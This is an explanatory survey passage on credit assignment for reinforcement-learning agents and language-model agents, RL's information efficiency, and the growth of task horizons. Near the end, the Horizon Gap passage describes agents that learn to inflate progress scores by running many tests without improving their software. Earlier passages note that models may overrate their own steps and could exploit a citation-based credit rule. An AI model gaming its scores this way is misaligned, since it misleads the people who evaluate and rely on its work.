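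To prevent this, Mesnard and colleagues train a second network to predict the action from the state and the summary Φ. They penalize the summary when the network's predicted probabilities differ from the policy's, and separately train the summary to predict the return. They prove that if Φ is independent of the action, given the state, the policy update is correct on average and the variance of the credit is no higher than with an ordinary baseline.

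The agent's own later choices also count as luck when the learner credits an earlier action. In the example with 100 later decisions, a Monte Carlo learner needed 800 episodes per option. With a perfect summary of the effects of all 100 decisions, the learner would see the action's own effect almost immediately.

Mesnard and colleagues tested CCA on a version of the key-and-door task in which the door is worth 1 point and each of ten apples is worth either 1 or 10, depending on the episode. If both values are equally likely, an agent that collects every apple earns 10 or 100 points from them, with a standard deviation of 45. By the earlier calculation, a Monte Carlo learner would need about 16,000 episodes with the key and as many without it to detect the door's 1 point. Knowing what the apples are worth in each episode removes this noise.

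CCA learned the task quickly and consistently over ten runs, while a standard actor-critic (policy gradient with a critic) needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. Both versions of HCA did worse than CCA. They also performed poorly when the apples had a fixed value, although the actor-critic solved that version of the task perfectly. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that HCA relies too heavily on learned hindsight probabilities and does not guarantee lower variance.

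This can happen even with exact probabilities. In the two-button example, the return version occasionally assigns a credit of −1.5, which gives its policy updates about 20% more variance than updates that subtract the average return of 0.5.

In a harder test, several tasks overlapped within one episode, so the agent made a choice in one room and learned the result only after visiting other rooms. CCA solved all the tasks within 500 million steps, while the actor-critic solved only those with large rewards, even after 2 billion.

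CCA can do worse than the standard method when there is little luck to remove, as it did in a simple one-step task with almost no noise in the rewards. The summary still revealed a little about the action, so the learner attributed part of the action's effect to chance. Performance fell dramatically when the penalty for revealing the action was weaker.

### Crediting rewards instead of states

Meulemans and colleagues found a different problem in the state version of HCA. Suppose an agent takes a key 25% of the time and then collects apples, which are available with or without the key. The state records whether the agent is holding the key. When the agent picks an apple while holding the key, the hindsight probability that it took the key is 1. Dividing this by the original probability gives a ratio of 1/0.25 = 4, so HCA wrongly credits the key for the apple.

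The apple reward by itself says nothing about the key. Given only that the agent received an apple, the probability that it had taken the key is still 25%, and the ratio is 1. Meulemans and colleagues therefore condition on the reward, or on a learned description of the object that gave it, instead of the whole state. Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), measures an action's contribution to a rewarding outcome u as

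w(s, a, u) = h(a|s, u) / π(a|s) − 1

Taking the key has a w of 0 for an apple. If only agents with the key can reach the treasure behind the door, taking the key has a w of 1/0.25 − 1 = 3 for the treasure, and walking past the key has a w of −1. The learner multiplies each later reward by its w, so apples no longer add noise to the credit for the key.

The problem with states is worst when every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Every earlier action then seems essential to reaching the state it led to, and the method is equivalent to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which uses raw returns as credit. Detailed states, such as images, are often nearly unique to one sequence of actions, but a policy may need that detail to act well.

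Meulemans and colleagues compared the methods on a one-dimensional track with 100 steps between the key and the door. They first gave each method exact probabilities and values, which they could calculate because the task was small. COCOA solved the task almost immediately and did as well as a learner with perfect Q-values, while both versions of HCA did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA still did best, across 30 runs, when it had to learn the probabilities with a neural network. As the distance between key and door increased, COCOA's performance stayed fairly stable, while every other method's performance fell.

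The choice of outcome still matters. When an apple and the treasure had the same value, the version that identified outcomes by their reward could not distinguish them and performed worse, while the version with learned descriptions still worked. Conversely, if every state gives a slightly different reward, the reward identifies the state and the original problem returns.

COCOA compares how often a reward follows each action on average. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a full counterfactual, which would also require holding everything outside the agent's control fixed and working out what a different action would have led to in a particular episode. CCA comes closer, and they suggest combining the two ideas.

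### When the hindsight model is wrong

Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that hindsight should be especially useful for rare outcomes, because the agent can credit every relevant action as soon as the outcome occurs. But this requires accurate hindsight probabilities, which the agent can learn only from examples of the outcome. Estimating a hindsight probability of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 64 successes, or about 640,000 attempts if one in 10,000 succeeds. Meulemans and colleagues expect COCOA to have the same trouble in complex tasks with sparse rewards, since its reward version learns only from steps that give a reward.

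The ratio is also unreliable when a policy nearly always chooses the same action. Suppose the policy chooses an alternative 1% of the time and the alternative has no effect on the outcome, so its hindsight probability is also 1%. If the model estimates 3%, the ratio is 3 instead of 1, and later rewards count three times as much toward the alternative's value as they should. The same two-point error would hardly matter for an action with a probability of 50%. If the policy never chooses the alternative, the alternative's ratio is undefined, and the usual action gets a ratio of 1 for every outcome. In the earlier example, the key would get no credit if the agent always took it after switching off the lamp.

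The right hindsight probabilities also change as the policy changes. If an agent starts pressing red 90% of the time, red will precede a larger share of successes, even though the button works as before. A model trained on an earlier policy's episodes is therefore out of date. In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues studied how to learn these probabilities efficiently from limited data and adapted HCA for Atari games. Among other changes, they added the policy's outputs to the hindsight model's outputs. Meulemans and colleagues use a similar method and prove that giving the model this information does not change the correct probabilities. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also addresses the difficulty of estimating the ratio in practice.

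More recent papers address remaining problems with both the models and the measure of credit. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) avoids a learned model in small tasks by counting how often events occur, and gives credit only to steps that pass its test. The exact test needs a table of states, which limits where it can be used. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) compares methods against five desirable properties. It finds that COCOA correctly gives no credit to actions without a causal effect, but can also give none to actions that have one, and that its credits need not add up to the return.

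Researchers have also begun to apply hindsight to language-model agents, in methods such as HCAPO. Zhang warns that knowing the outcome is not enough to tell whether an action helped cause it or the agent was lucky. A language model that reviews a finished task may praise a decision because the task succeeded, even if a different decision would have worked just as well. To check, a developer would have to restore the situation before the decision and try the alternative.

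## How is credit assigned when language models are trained on long tasks?

Some long tasks require one long answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and training has to divide credit among the answer's tokens. In others, the model works as an agent over many turns, and in each turn it writes a message or calls a tool, then reads the result. Training then has to find which turns mattered and which tokens mattered within each turn. Zhang gives typical lengths for both kinds of task.

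| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated chores and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Desktop tasks (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

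Agent tasks differ from math problems in more than length. A program can often check a line of algebra, but whether a web search was a good idea depends on what it returns. An agent's actions also vary more in importance, since the wrong tool can ruin a task while clumsy formatting may do no harm. And much of the agent's environment is hidden from it, so a choice that turned out badly may still have been the best one given what the agent knew. According to Zhang, most current methods ignore whether a choice was reasonable at the time and assign credit by outcome alone.

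### One number for the whole attempt

Most of the methods below start from *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It is a policy gradient method without a critic. To get a baseline, the model attempts the same task G times, and GRPO uses the average reward μ of the group as its estimate of the expected return. It then divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards:

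Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Suppose a successful attempt gets a reward of 1, a failed one gets 0, and a share p of the attempts succeed. Then μ = p and σ = √(p(1 − p)), so the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure. With 2 successes in 8 attempts, p is 0.25, so every token of a successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token of a failed one gets about −0.58. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

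For example, suppose an agent has to buy a particular jacket in size M. All eight attempts run the same search and reach the same results page. Four then open the right jacket, A, and four open the wrong one, B. Of the four that open A, two choose size M and succeed, and two choose size L and fail. In the two attempts that chose size L, the search and the choice of jacket were correct, but GRPO gives those steps an advantage of −0.58, the same as it gives the choice of the wrong size.

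Over the whole group, some of these errors cancel. The search appears in all eight attempts, so its credits add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 = 0. Opening A gets about +2.31 in total and opening B about −2.31, so the model learns to prefer A. GRPO's credit is Monte Carlo credit with a baseline, and its weakness is noise. Errors also cancel only when several attempts contain the same turn. In tasks of 50 turns, eight attempts soon diverge, so many turns occur only once and nothing offsets an undeserved penalty. Zhang cites the RAGEN experiments, in which agents trained on one reward per episode ended up repeating the same safe actions.

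*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out another flaw: GRPO's baseline never changes during an attempt. Once the agent has opened A, its chance of success is 50%, so choosing the wrong size lowers that chance by 0.5. GRPO still compares the failure with the 25% chance of success at the start, so it assigns a penalty of only 0.25 before scaling.

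### Critics and process rewards

A learned critic would update the baseline at every turn. ArCHer, an early method for agents, uses temporal-difference learning on stored attempts to train a critic on whole turns. It then uses the critic's values as rewards for the tokens within each turn. SWEET-RL gives its critic information that the agent lacks, such as the correct answer. The critic is needed only during training, so the finished agent can work without that information.

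Critics take a lot of memory and computation because they are often about as large as the model being trained, and they are hard to train when rewards are rare. But the evidence against them is mixed. In earlier results quoted by Tan and colleagues, PPO with a critic beat GRPO when both trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. PPO succeeded on 80.4% of tasks against GRPO's 77.6% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 68.7% against 66.1% on WebShop, a simulated online store. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, PPO did much worse than GRPO on ALFWorld, at 54.4% against 72.8%.

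A *process reward model* scores the intermediate steps of an answer, while an outcome reward scores only the result. People can label steps to train it, but this is slow and costly. Math-Shepherd automated the labelling by having a model continue a solution several times from each step, and marking the step as correct if enough continuations reached the right answer. Such a score estimates the chance of success after the step, so a step's credit is the change in score it causes.

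The way training combines the scores also affects which solutions it favors. Suppose a five-step solution has scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and a correct three-step solution has 0.9 for every step. The first has the higher total, 3.7 against 2.7, even though its third step is wrong, so a model that maximizes the sum can offset an error with safe-looking steps. The method PURE instead uses the lowest score from each point onward, which gives the two solutions 0.1 and 0.9 when measured from the start.

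Process rewards are harder to obtain for agents, because continuing from a given turn means running the tools again. AgentPRM avoids this by training its step scores with temporal-difference learning, and it reportedly needs an eighth as many samples as repeated continuation. Other methods use a language model to judge each turn. A 2025 design uses programs to check turns where possible, such as database queries, and a language-model judge for the rest. It did better than either kind of score alone. Zhang warns that a model judging its own steps may systematically overrate them.

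### Restarting from the middle

A developer can measure the chance of success instead of training a model to predict it. VinePPO samples several completions from intermediate points in an answer and uses the share that are correct as the value of each point. If 2 of 8 completions succeed before a step and 6 of 8 succeed after it, the estimated credit for the step is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. VinePPO outperformed PPO with a learned critic on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

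These estimates are noisy unless there are many continuations. With 8 continuations and a true success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 0.18 for each value and about 0.25 for the difference between two values. Reducing the error of the difference to 0.05 takes about 200 continuations at each point. For agents, every restart also requires resetting the environment to an earlier state, which Zhang notes can take seconds to minutes for a browser or a software container. Restarting eight times after every turn of a 100-turn attempt would take about as many turns as 400 complete attempts.

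*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by restarting at only one point per attempt. The agent makes several short runs from the same starting point, then several continuations from the end of each run. Actions in a short run get credit according to how often the continuations from its endpoint succeed. Actions in a continuation get credit only by comparison with other continuations from the same endpoint. In the shopping example, the method would compare opening A with opening B, and choosing size M with choosing size L.

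One method is to start the agent near the end of known successful attempts and move the starting point backwards once it succeeds reliably from there. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 96.1% on ALFWorld and 82.6% on WebShop. The method needs a successful example of each training task, which developers may not have for new kinds of work.

### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

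Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state by chance, so a learner can compare what followed without restarting the task from that state. GiGPO groups all turns that begin from an identical observation, such as the same web page, and standardizes the returns that follow within each group. It adds this turn-level credit to GRPO's advantage.

GiGPO compares the four attempts that reached the page for jacket A. Choosing size M there gets +1 and choosing size L gets −1, which corrects the outdated baseline. But on the results page the group contains all eight attempts, and each turn is still judged by how its attempt ended. So, ignoring discounting, an attempt that opened A and later chose the wrong size still gets −0.58 for opening A.

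Matching also has limits. The same observation can follow different histories, as when an agent reaches a page with the wrong item already in its basket. A turn that starts from a state no other attempt visited can't be compared with anything.

### Using the outcome to judge each action

HCAPO, the method of Tan and colleagues, adapts hindsight credit assignment to language models. It puts the successful outcome into the prompt and computes the probability that the agent's own language model then assigns to each action the agent took, which avoids training a separate hindsight model. An action's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. HCAPO divides each score by the average score of all actions in the attempt, limits the ratio to a fixed range, and multiplies the final reward by the result.

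If three actions have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their ratios to the mean score are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. HCAPO standardizes these ratios and adds them to GRPO's advantage. In successful attempts, it sets negative hindsight signals to zero so that they don't lower any action's advantage.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HCAPO's success rate was 73.8% on WebShop and 91.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 66.1% and 77.6% for GRPO. The agent also took about 5.8 steps on WebShop instead of 7.8. Scoring took only 8.3% of training time because the model just has to reread the attempts. But GiGPO's success rates in the same comparison were 72.8% and 90.8%, so HCAPO's lead over it is smaller than the variation between training runs.

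The ratio also differs from the original one, which divides by the action's prior probability and so gives 1 to an action that the agent was certain to take. HCAPO instead divides by the average hindsight probability of all actions in the attempt, so a routine action that is easy to predict can get a ratio well above 1 without having helped. Tan and colleagues justify the substitution by noting that an action's prior probability is the average of its hindsight probabilities over all outcomes, but their average is over different actions and a single outcome.

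The hindsight signal also cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones in a failed attempt that gets a reward of 0. Multiplying 0 by the ratio still gives 0, so choosing the wrong size gets the same signal as the correct search before it.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, found a case in which the hindsight ratio needs no model. If the task ends in either success or failure, and each action always leads to the same next state, Bayes' rule reduces the ratio to

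ρ(s, a) = Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

where Φ is the probability of eventual success from a state and s′ is the state that the action leads to. GraphHCA merges all attempts into one graph, with a single node for each distinct state. It estimates Φ for each node as the average over the states that followed it, weighted by how often each one followed. It also multiplies by 0.95 per step, so that detours cost something. The credit for an action is log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s), which GraphHCA standardizes among all the actions taken from the same state.

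Without the 0.95, Φ is 0.25 on the results page, 0.5 on A's page and 0 on B's page. GraphHCA replaces the 0 with 0.01 to keep the logarithm finite. Opening A therefore gets +1 and opening B gets −1, regardless of how the attempt ended. Adding GRPO's advantage gives the following totals for the choice of jacket.

| Choice and result | GRPO | GRPO plus GraphHCA |
|---|---|---|
| Opened A, succeeded | +1.73 | +2.73 |
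| Opened A, failed | −0.58 | +0.42 |
| Opened B, failed | −0.58 | −1.58 |

The correct choice now gets positive credit even in a failed attempt, because the two successful attempts show that A was worth opening. In a test on ALFWorld with the smaller model, averaging over what followed reached 95.7%, compared with 90.1% for counting only the best continuation. The extra calculations took 0.062% of each training step's time.

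This efficiency requires that the chance of success depend only on the current state and that the software recognize when two states are the same. Simulated stores and puzzles come close to meeting these conditions. Live websites can fall short because the same click may lead to different pages, and two pages that look identical may correspond to different stock levels.

### Deciding how far to trust turn-level credit

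GiGPO combines turn-level and episode-level credit in the same proportion at every turn. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the proportion from turn to turn. Its method, GACA, measures the surprise of each response, or how improbable it was under the model, relative to the average for that attempt. A response with average surprise gets 75% of its credit from the turn-level comparison, and one with at least twice the average gets all of its credit that way. The idea is that an unlikely response often marks a point where the agent could have acted differently, so the details of that turn matter more.

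GACA reached a 96.9% success rate on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Episode-level credit alone reached 85.9%, turn-level credit alone 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture of the two 93.1%. Shuffling the surprise scores among the turns of each attempt lowered GACA's success rate to 88.5%, which suggests that it matters which turns get the finer credit. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single trained model, so some of the differences may be luck. Surprise is also an imperfect measure of importance, because a response can be unusual only in its wording.

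For longer research tasks, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, have the agent name the important turns itself. When its context fills up, the agent writes a summary to replace the earlier text and cites the turns that contained important evidence. Cited turns in successful attempts get extra credit. An agent could exploit this by citing every turn, so Self-Credit checks the citations against other attempts at the same question. It treats two searches as matching if they return largely the same documents, and adjusts the credit as follows:

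- If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a matching turn, its positive credit grows further.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite it, the extra credit disappears.
- If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it, its negative credit can grow.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches, Self-Credit beat the strongest competing training method by 8.5 percentage points with Qwen3-8B and by 5.6 with Qwen3-32B. The test set has only 83 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 points. The method also led by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, two other sets of research tasks, so the improvement is more likely to be real.

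Self-Credit changes the size of a turn's credit but never its sign, so a useful search in a failed attempt still gets negative credit, even if successful attempts cite the same search. Yin and colleagues also assume that turns contribute independently to the result, which fails when one search is useful only because of what an earlier one found.

### Why the reported gains are hard to rank

Four of these methods have results on ALFWorld and WebShop with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives their success rates in percent, next to the GRPO figures each paper uses for comparison.

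| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | GRPO on ALFWorld | GRPO on WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 91.4 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GraphHCA | 96.9 | 82.4 | 73.4 | 75.4 |
| GACA | 98.2 | 83.6 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| *Depth Before Breadth* | 96.1 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 66.1 |

GRPO's WebShop result is 66.1% in three of the papers and 75.4% in the fourth. HCAPO scores 7.7 points above the lower figure and 1.6 points below the higher one. GiGPO's result on the same benchmark with the same model ranges from 72.8% in Tan and colleagues' comparison to 82.0% in Zhu and colleagues', a larger gap than most of those between different methods.

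Much of this comes from copying baselines from earlier papers instead of rerunning them. Training length also differs. GACA's smaller model trained for up to 300 updates on ALFWorld, while GraphHCA used 150. After 150 updates, that GACA model scored 92.2%, below GraphHCA's 95.7% with a model of the same size. The margins of error also measure different things, since GraphHCA's cover three training runs and GACA's on ALFWorld cover three evaluations of one trained model.

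Zhang examined 42 papers on credit assignment for language models. Nearly all compared their method with one that uses episode-level credit, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget. Ten reported results from repeated training runs, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty. Zhang therefore declined to rank the methods. Experiments within single papers, such as GACA's test with shuffled scores, are better evidence because they change only the credit rule.

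### When credit is a causal effect

A higher success rate shows that a credit rule is useful for training, but not that the credits it assigns match the true effects of the actions. Zhang proves two propositions about when those effects can be known.

Suppose a developer restores the agent and its environment to exactly the state before an action, runs the original action in some copies and an alternative in others, and lets the same policy continue under the same rules. The difference in average reward between the two groups is an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one action over the other. If the original succeeds 60% of the time and the alternative 40%, the difference equals two standard errors after 48 runs of each.

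The result depends on which alternative action is used for comparison and on the policy that continues afterwards. Opening jacket A may look excellent compared with opening jacket B, but worthless compared with opening another listing for jacket A. The earlier state must also be restored exactly. Feeding the earlier text back into the model does not necessarily reproduce its internal numerical state, and it does not restore a website or file that has changed. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to measure how much they differ, because a difference between two actions means little if it is smaller than the difference between identical runs.

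The second proposition is that logs of text, actions and rewards may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang's proof uses a hidden variable Z that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The logged text is always the same, the agent chooses action 1 when Z = 1 and action 0 when Z = 0, and the reward is always 1.

Suppose an agent can submit a form with button 0 or button 1. It sees a screenshot that indicates which button to use, but the log keeps only the text. The agent uses each button in half of the logged attempts, and all of those attempts succeed. The log doesn't record what the other button would have done. The table gives two possibilities.

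| Hidden state | Button used | Reward | Other button, world 1 | Other button, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, button 1 always works and button 0 works only when Z = 0, so using button 1 instead of button 0 raises the average reward by ½. In world 2, button 0 always works and button 1 works only when Z = 1, so the same change lowers the average reward by ½. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no amount of logged data is enough to distinguish them.

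Adding the screenshot to the log would not be enough, because the agent never tried the other button in either state. To learn the effect from logs alone, the learner needs a record of everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, and examples of both actions in each recorded situation. Restoring the state and pressing the other button would show the effect directly.

The choice of button depends on something missing from the log, as the inspections did in the earlier example of the rattling machines. A model that learns from its own attempts avoids this problem if the log contains the full context the model had when it chose.

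Few of the methods above restore states exactly. GiGPO and GraphHCA match states by what the agent observed, which works if the observation captures everything relevant. HCAPO's scores depend on the model's judgement of which actions fit a successful outcome. Zhang accepts that such estimates can improve training, but thinks developers should call them predictions unless they have checked them against restored states.

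### Tested lengths and real lengths

According to Zhang, researchers have tested current methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, while agents that fix software bugs routinely take 50 to more than 100. GACA's experiments allowed at most 50 steps on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop, and HCAPO's agents finished WebShop tasks in about six steps. Success on these tasks does not show that the methods work when a mistake on turn 3 causes a failure on turn 90.

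Some of the methods should have more trouble at that length. If each attempt has an 80% chance per turn of staying on a common path, about 11% are still on it after 10 turns, but only about one in 70,000 after 50. This estimate is pessimistic because real attempts can diverge and meet again, but matching will generally yield fewer comparisons in long, open-ended tasks. Restarting also takes more compute. Zhang expects methods that divide a task into several levels to do best, though most existing ones use only two levels, such as turns and tokens.

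*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviews 1,547 papers on long tasks and finds that a single final reward becomes less informative as tasks grow longer. Researchers usually respond by scoring intermediate steps, both to train agents and to evaluate them. Chen and colleagues warn that the training and evaluation scores may be based on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. For example, if both scores rise when an agent runs more tests, training will produce agents that run many tests, and their evaluation scores will improve even if their software does not.

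## What does learning from longer tasks cost, and can short tasks replace them?

If a language model writes a million tokens during a task and then learns only whether it passed, it gets very little information for that much computation. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how little information such tasks provide for the computation they use and compared them with pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model predicts the next token of existing text and is given the correct token after every prediction.

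Ord measures information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. GPT-4 has about 100,000 possible tokens, so identifying one without any context takes about 16 bits. But a partly trained model can predict much of the next token from the context. Ord estimates that for most of pre-training, each token provides about 3 bits of new information. As a rough check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's weights, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by about 10¹³ tokens of training text, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

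In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model gets at most 1 bit of information per attempt, and only after the attempt is finished. DeepSeek-R1 used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per competition problem, so it got less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Agent tasks can be much longer. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time with a budget of about 16 million tokens. Ord guesses that about 1 million of those were output tokens, so training on such tasks would provide less than 1 bit per million tokens, roughly a millionth of the rate in pre-training.

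### Why a pass or fail gives at most one bit

If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information per attempt is highest, at 1 bit, when the success rate p is 50% and the result is hardest to predict. At p = 5%, a success provides 4.3 bits but happens only once in 20 attempts on average. The other 19 results provide 0.07 bits each, so the average is 0.29 bits per attempt.

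The last column of the table shows how often GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight attempts because all succeed or all fail.

| Success rate | Information per attempt (bits) | Groups of eight with no contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |

The numbers are the same if success and failure are swapped, so a model that already succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per attempt. Ord points out that this could make it expensive to train models to be as reliable as many practical uses require.

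These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. Partial credit would raise the limit, in theory to 32 bits for a reward stored as a 32-bit number, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Process rewards add scores during the attempt. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether a program works is nearly always useful for learning to program, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is not.

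A pre-trained model may also need few bits of information to improve. If it can already approach a task in 1,024 ways and only one works, ten bits are enough to identify that one. Learning to program from scratch would take far more. Ord suspects that the main loss is in breadth, because pre-training taught models thousands of skills nobody had planned, while he expects reinforcement learning to improve mostly the skills developers choose to train.

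### The dispute over scaling

Ord made a related claim about computation in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, relying mainly on charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. For o1, the first of these models, using 100 times more computation to answer each question raised the score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times more training computation.

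Developers initially used so little computation for reinforcement learning that early increases added little to the training total. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of the computation used for pre-training, the total rises by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reinforcement learning before further scaling would add substantially to the total.

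Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra computation at the time of use is often more cost-effective, but considers the data too limited to support the 10,000-fold figure. It also points out that better algorithms can change the slope. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale than o1, an improved training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate these savings, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on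 benchmarks. Cheaper tokens make each attempt less expensive, but they don't change Ord's estimate of information per episode, because a pass or fail still provides at most one bit.

### Computation, waiting and repetition

Longer tasks can raise the computation and calendar time per episode, as well as the number of episodes the learner needs. Running many copies of the agent in parallel lets the learner collect a given number of episodes sooner, but it doesn't reduce any of these three quantities.

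Suppose training takes 10,000 episodes of one hour each, in 100 rounds of 100, and the learner updates the policy after every round. One copy of the agent would need 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months. A hundred copies running in parallel would need 100 hours but use the same total computation. A thousand copies would also need 100 hours, because each round must finish before the learner can update the policy for the next one. If each episode lasted a month instead, the 100 rounds would take more than eight years however many copies ran.

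The developer could run all 10,000 month-long episodes at once, but they would all come from the initial policy, so none of the data would reflect later improvements. The developer could instead start new episodes every day. After the first month, results would arrive daily, but they would be off-policy data from a month-old policy. Ord cites the technology writer Steve Newman, who objects that an agent trained on projects of this length would learn only one bit a month. A thousand copies could provide up to a thousand bits a month, but the first bits would still take a month to arrive.

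Faster hardware can shorten an episode if the model spends most of the time generating text, but not if the agent has to wait for a customer to reply or a crop to grow. Developers can also leave the longest episodes until later in training. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent that first imitates recordings of very long tasks. The developers cut these recordings into overlapping pieces and keep the early context in each one. They then train the agent with reinforcement learning in stages, each with a longer time limit than the last.

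The number of episodes an agent needs depends on how noisy its returns are and how often it succeeds. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the variance of the return after a given action can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In the earlier example, where later decisions were independent, the variance grew only in proportion to the number of those decisions. Zhang concludes that no single multiplier based on length applies everywhere, because the noise also depends on the baseline and the agent's trajectories.

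The problem of rare success is easier to measure. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on the simulated chores of ALFWorld. Its success rate was 76.7% on tasks that need at most four steps and 53.5% on those that need more than seven. In training, 39% to 47% of attempts made partial progress but got zero reward, the same as complete failures. The paper's method gives credit at milestones, which raised the share of useful attempts from 23.7% to 82.0%. The gap can be much larger on harder problems. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that its method could train on about 95% of attempts, compared with about 0.2% for a sparse outcome reward.

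*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that training on final results alone, without intermediate rewards, can be enough even for long interactive tasks. It attributes the apparent limit on small models' performance to flaws in common training practice.

### Task length has kept growing

Despite these costs, agents have succeeded at longer and longer tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days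 over the whole period since 2019.

The newest figures are the least certain. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also omits some models and adds others late.

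A model with a horizon of 16 hours may work for much less time than that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the system. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. The paper recommends measuring turns, tokens, clock time and external changes separately. METR's tasks are largely software work, which an agent can often do much faster than a person. A program can often check the result immediately. Growth in the horizon on these tasks therefore shows that developers have coped with the computation that longer tasks need, but it is little evidence of progress on tasks whose results take months to appear.

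In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a contest, *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, in which he asked why progress had not slowed despite two reasons to expect that it would. If an agent has to work for days before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, the reward signal per unit of computation should fall. Developers had also already made several large increases in reinforcement-learning computation that they could not immediately repeat.

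In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Sean Goedecke suggests that developers may be getting far more out of the same hardware, largely by fixing mistakes. He cites a story that the initial GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers at too low a precision. If errors like that waste most of a training run, fixing them could more than offset the extra compute that longer tasks need. Goedecke also questions whether anyone can tell how fast progress is, since people find it hard to judge systems about as capable as themselves.

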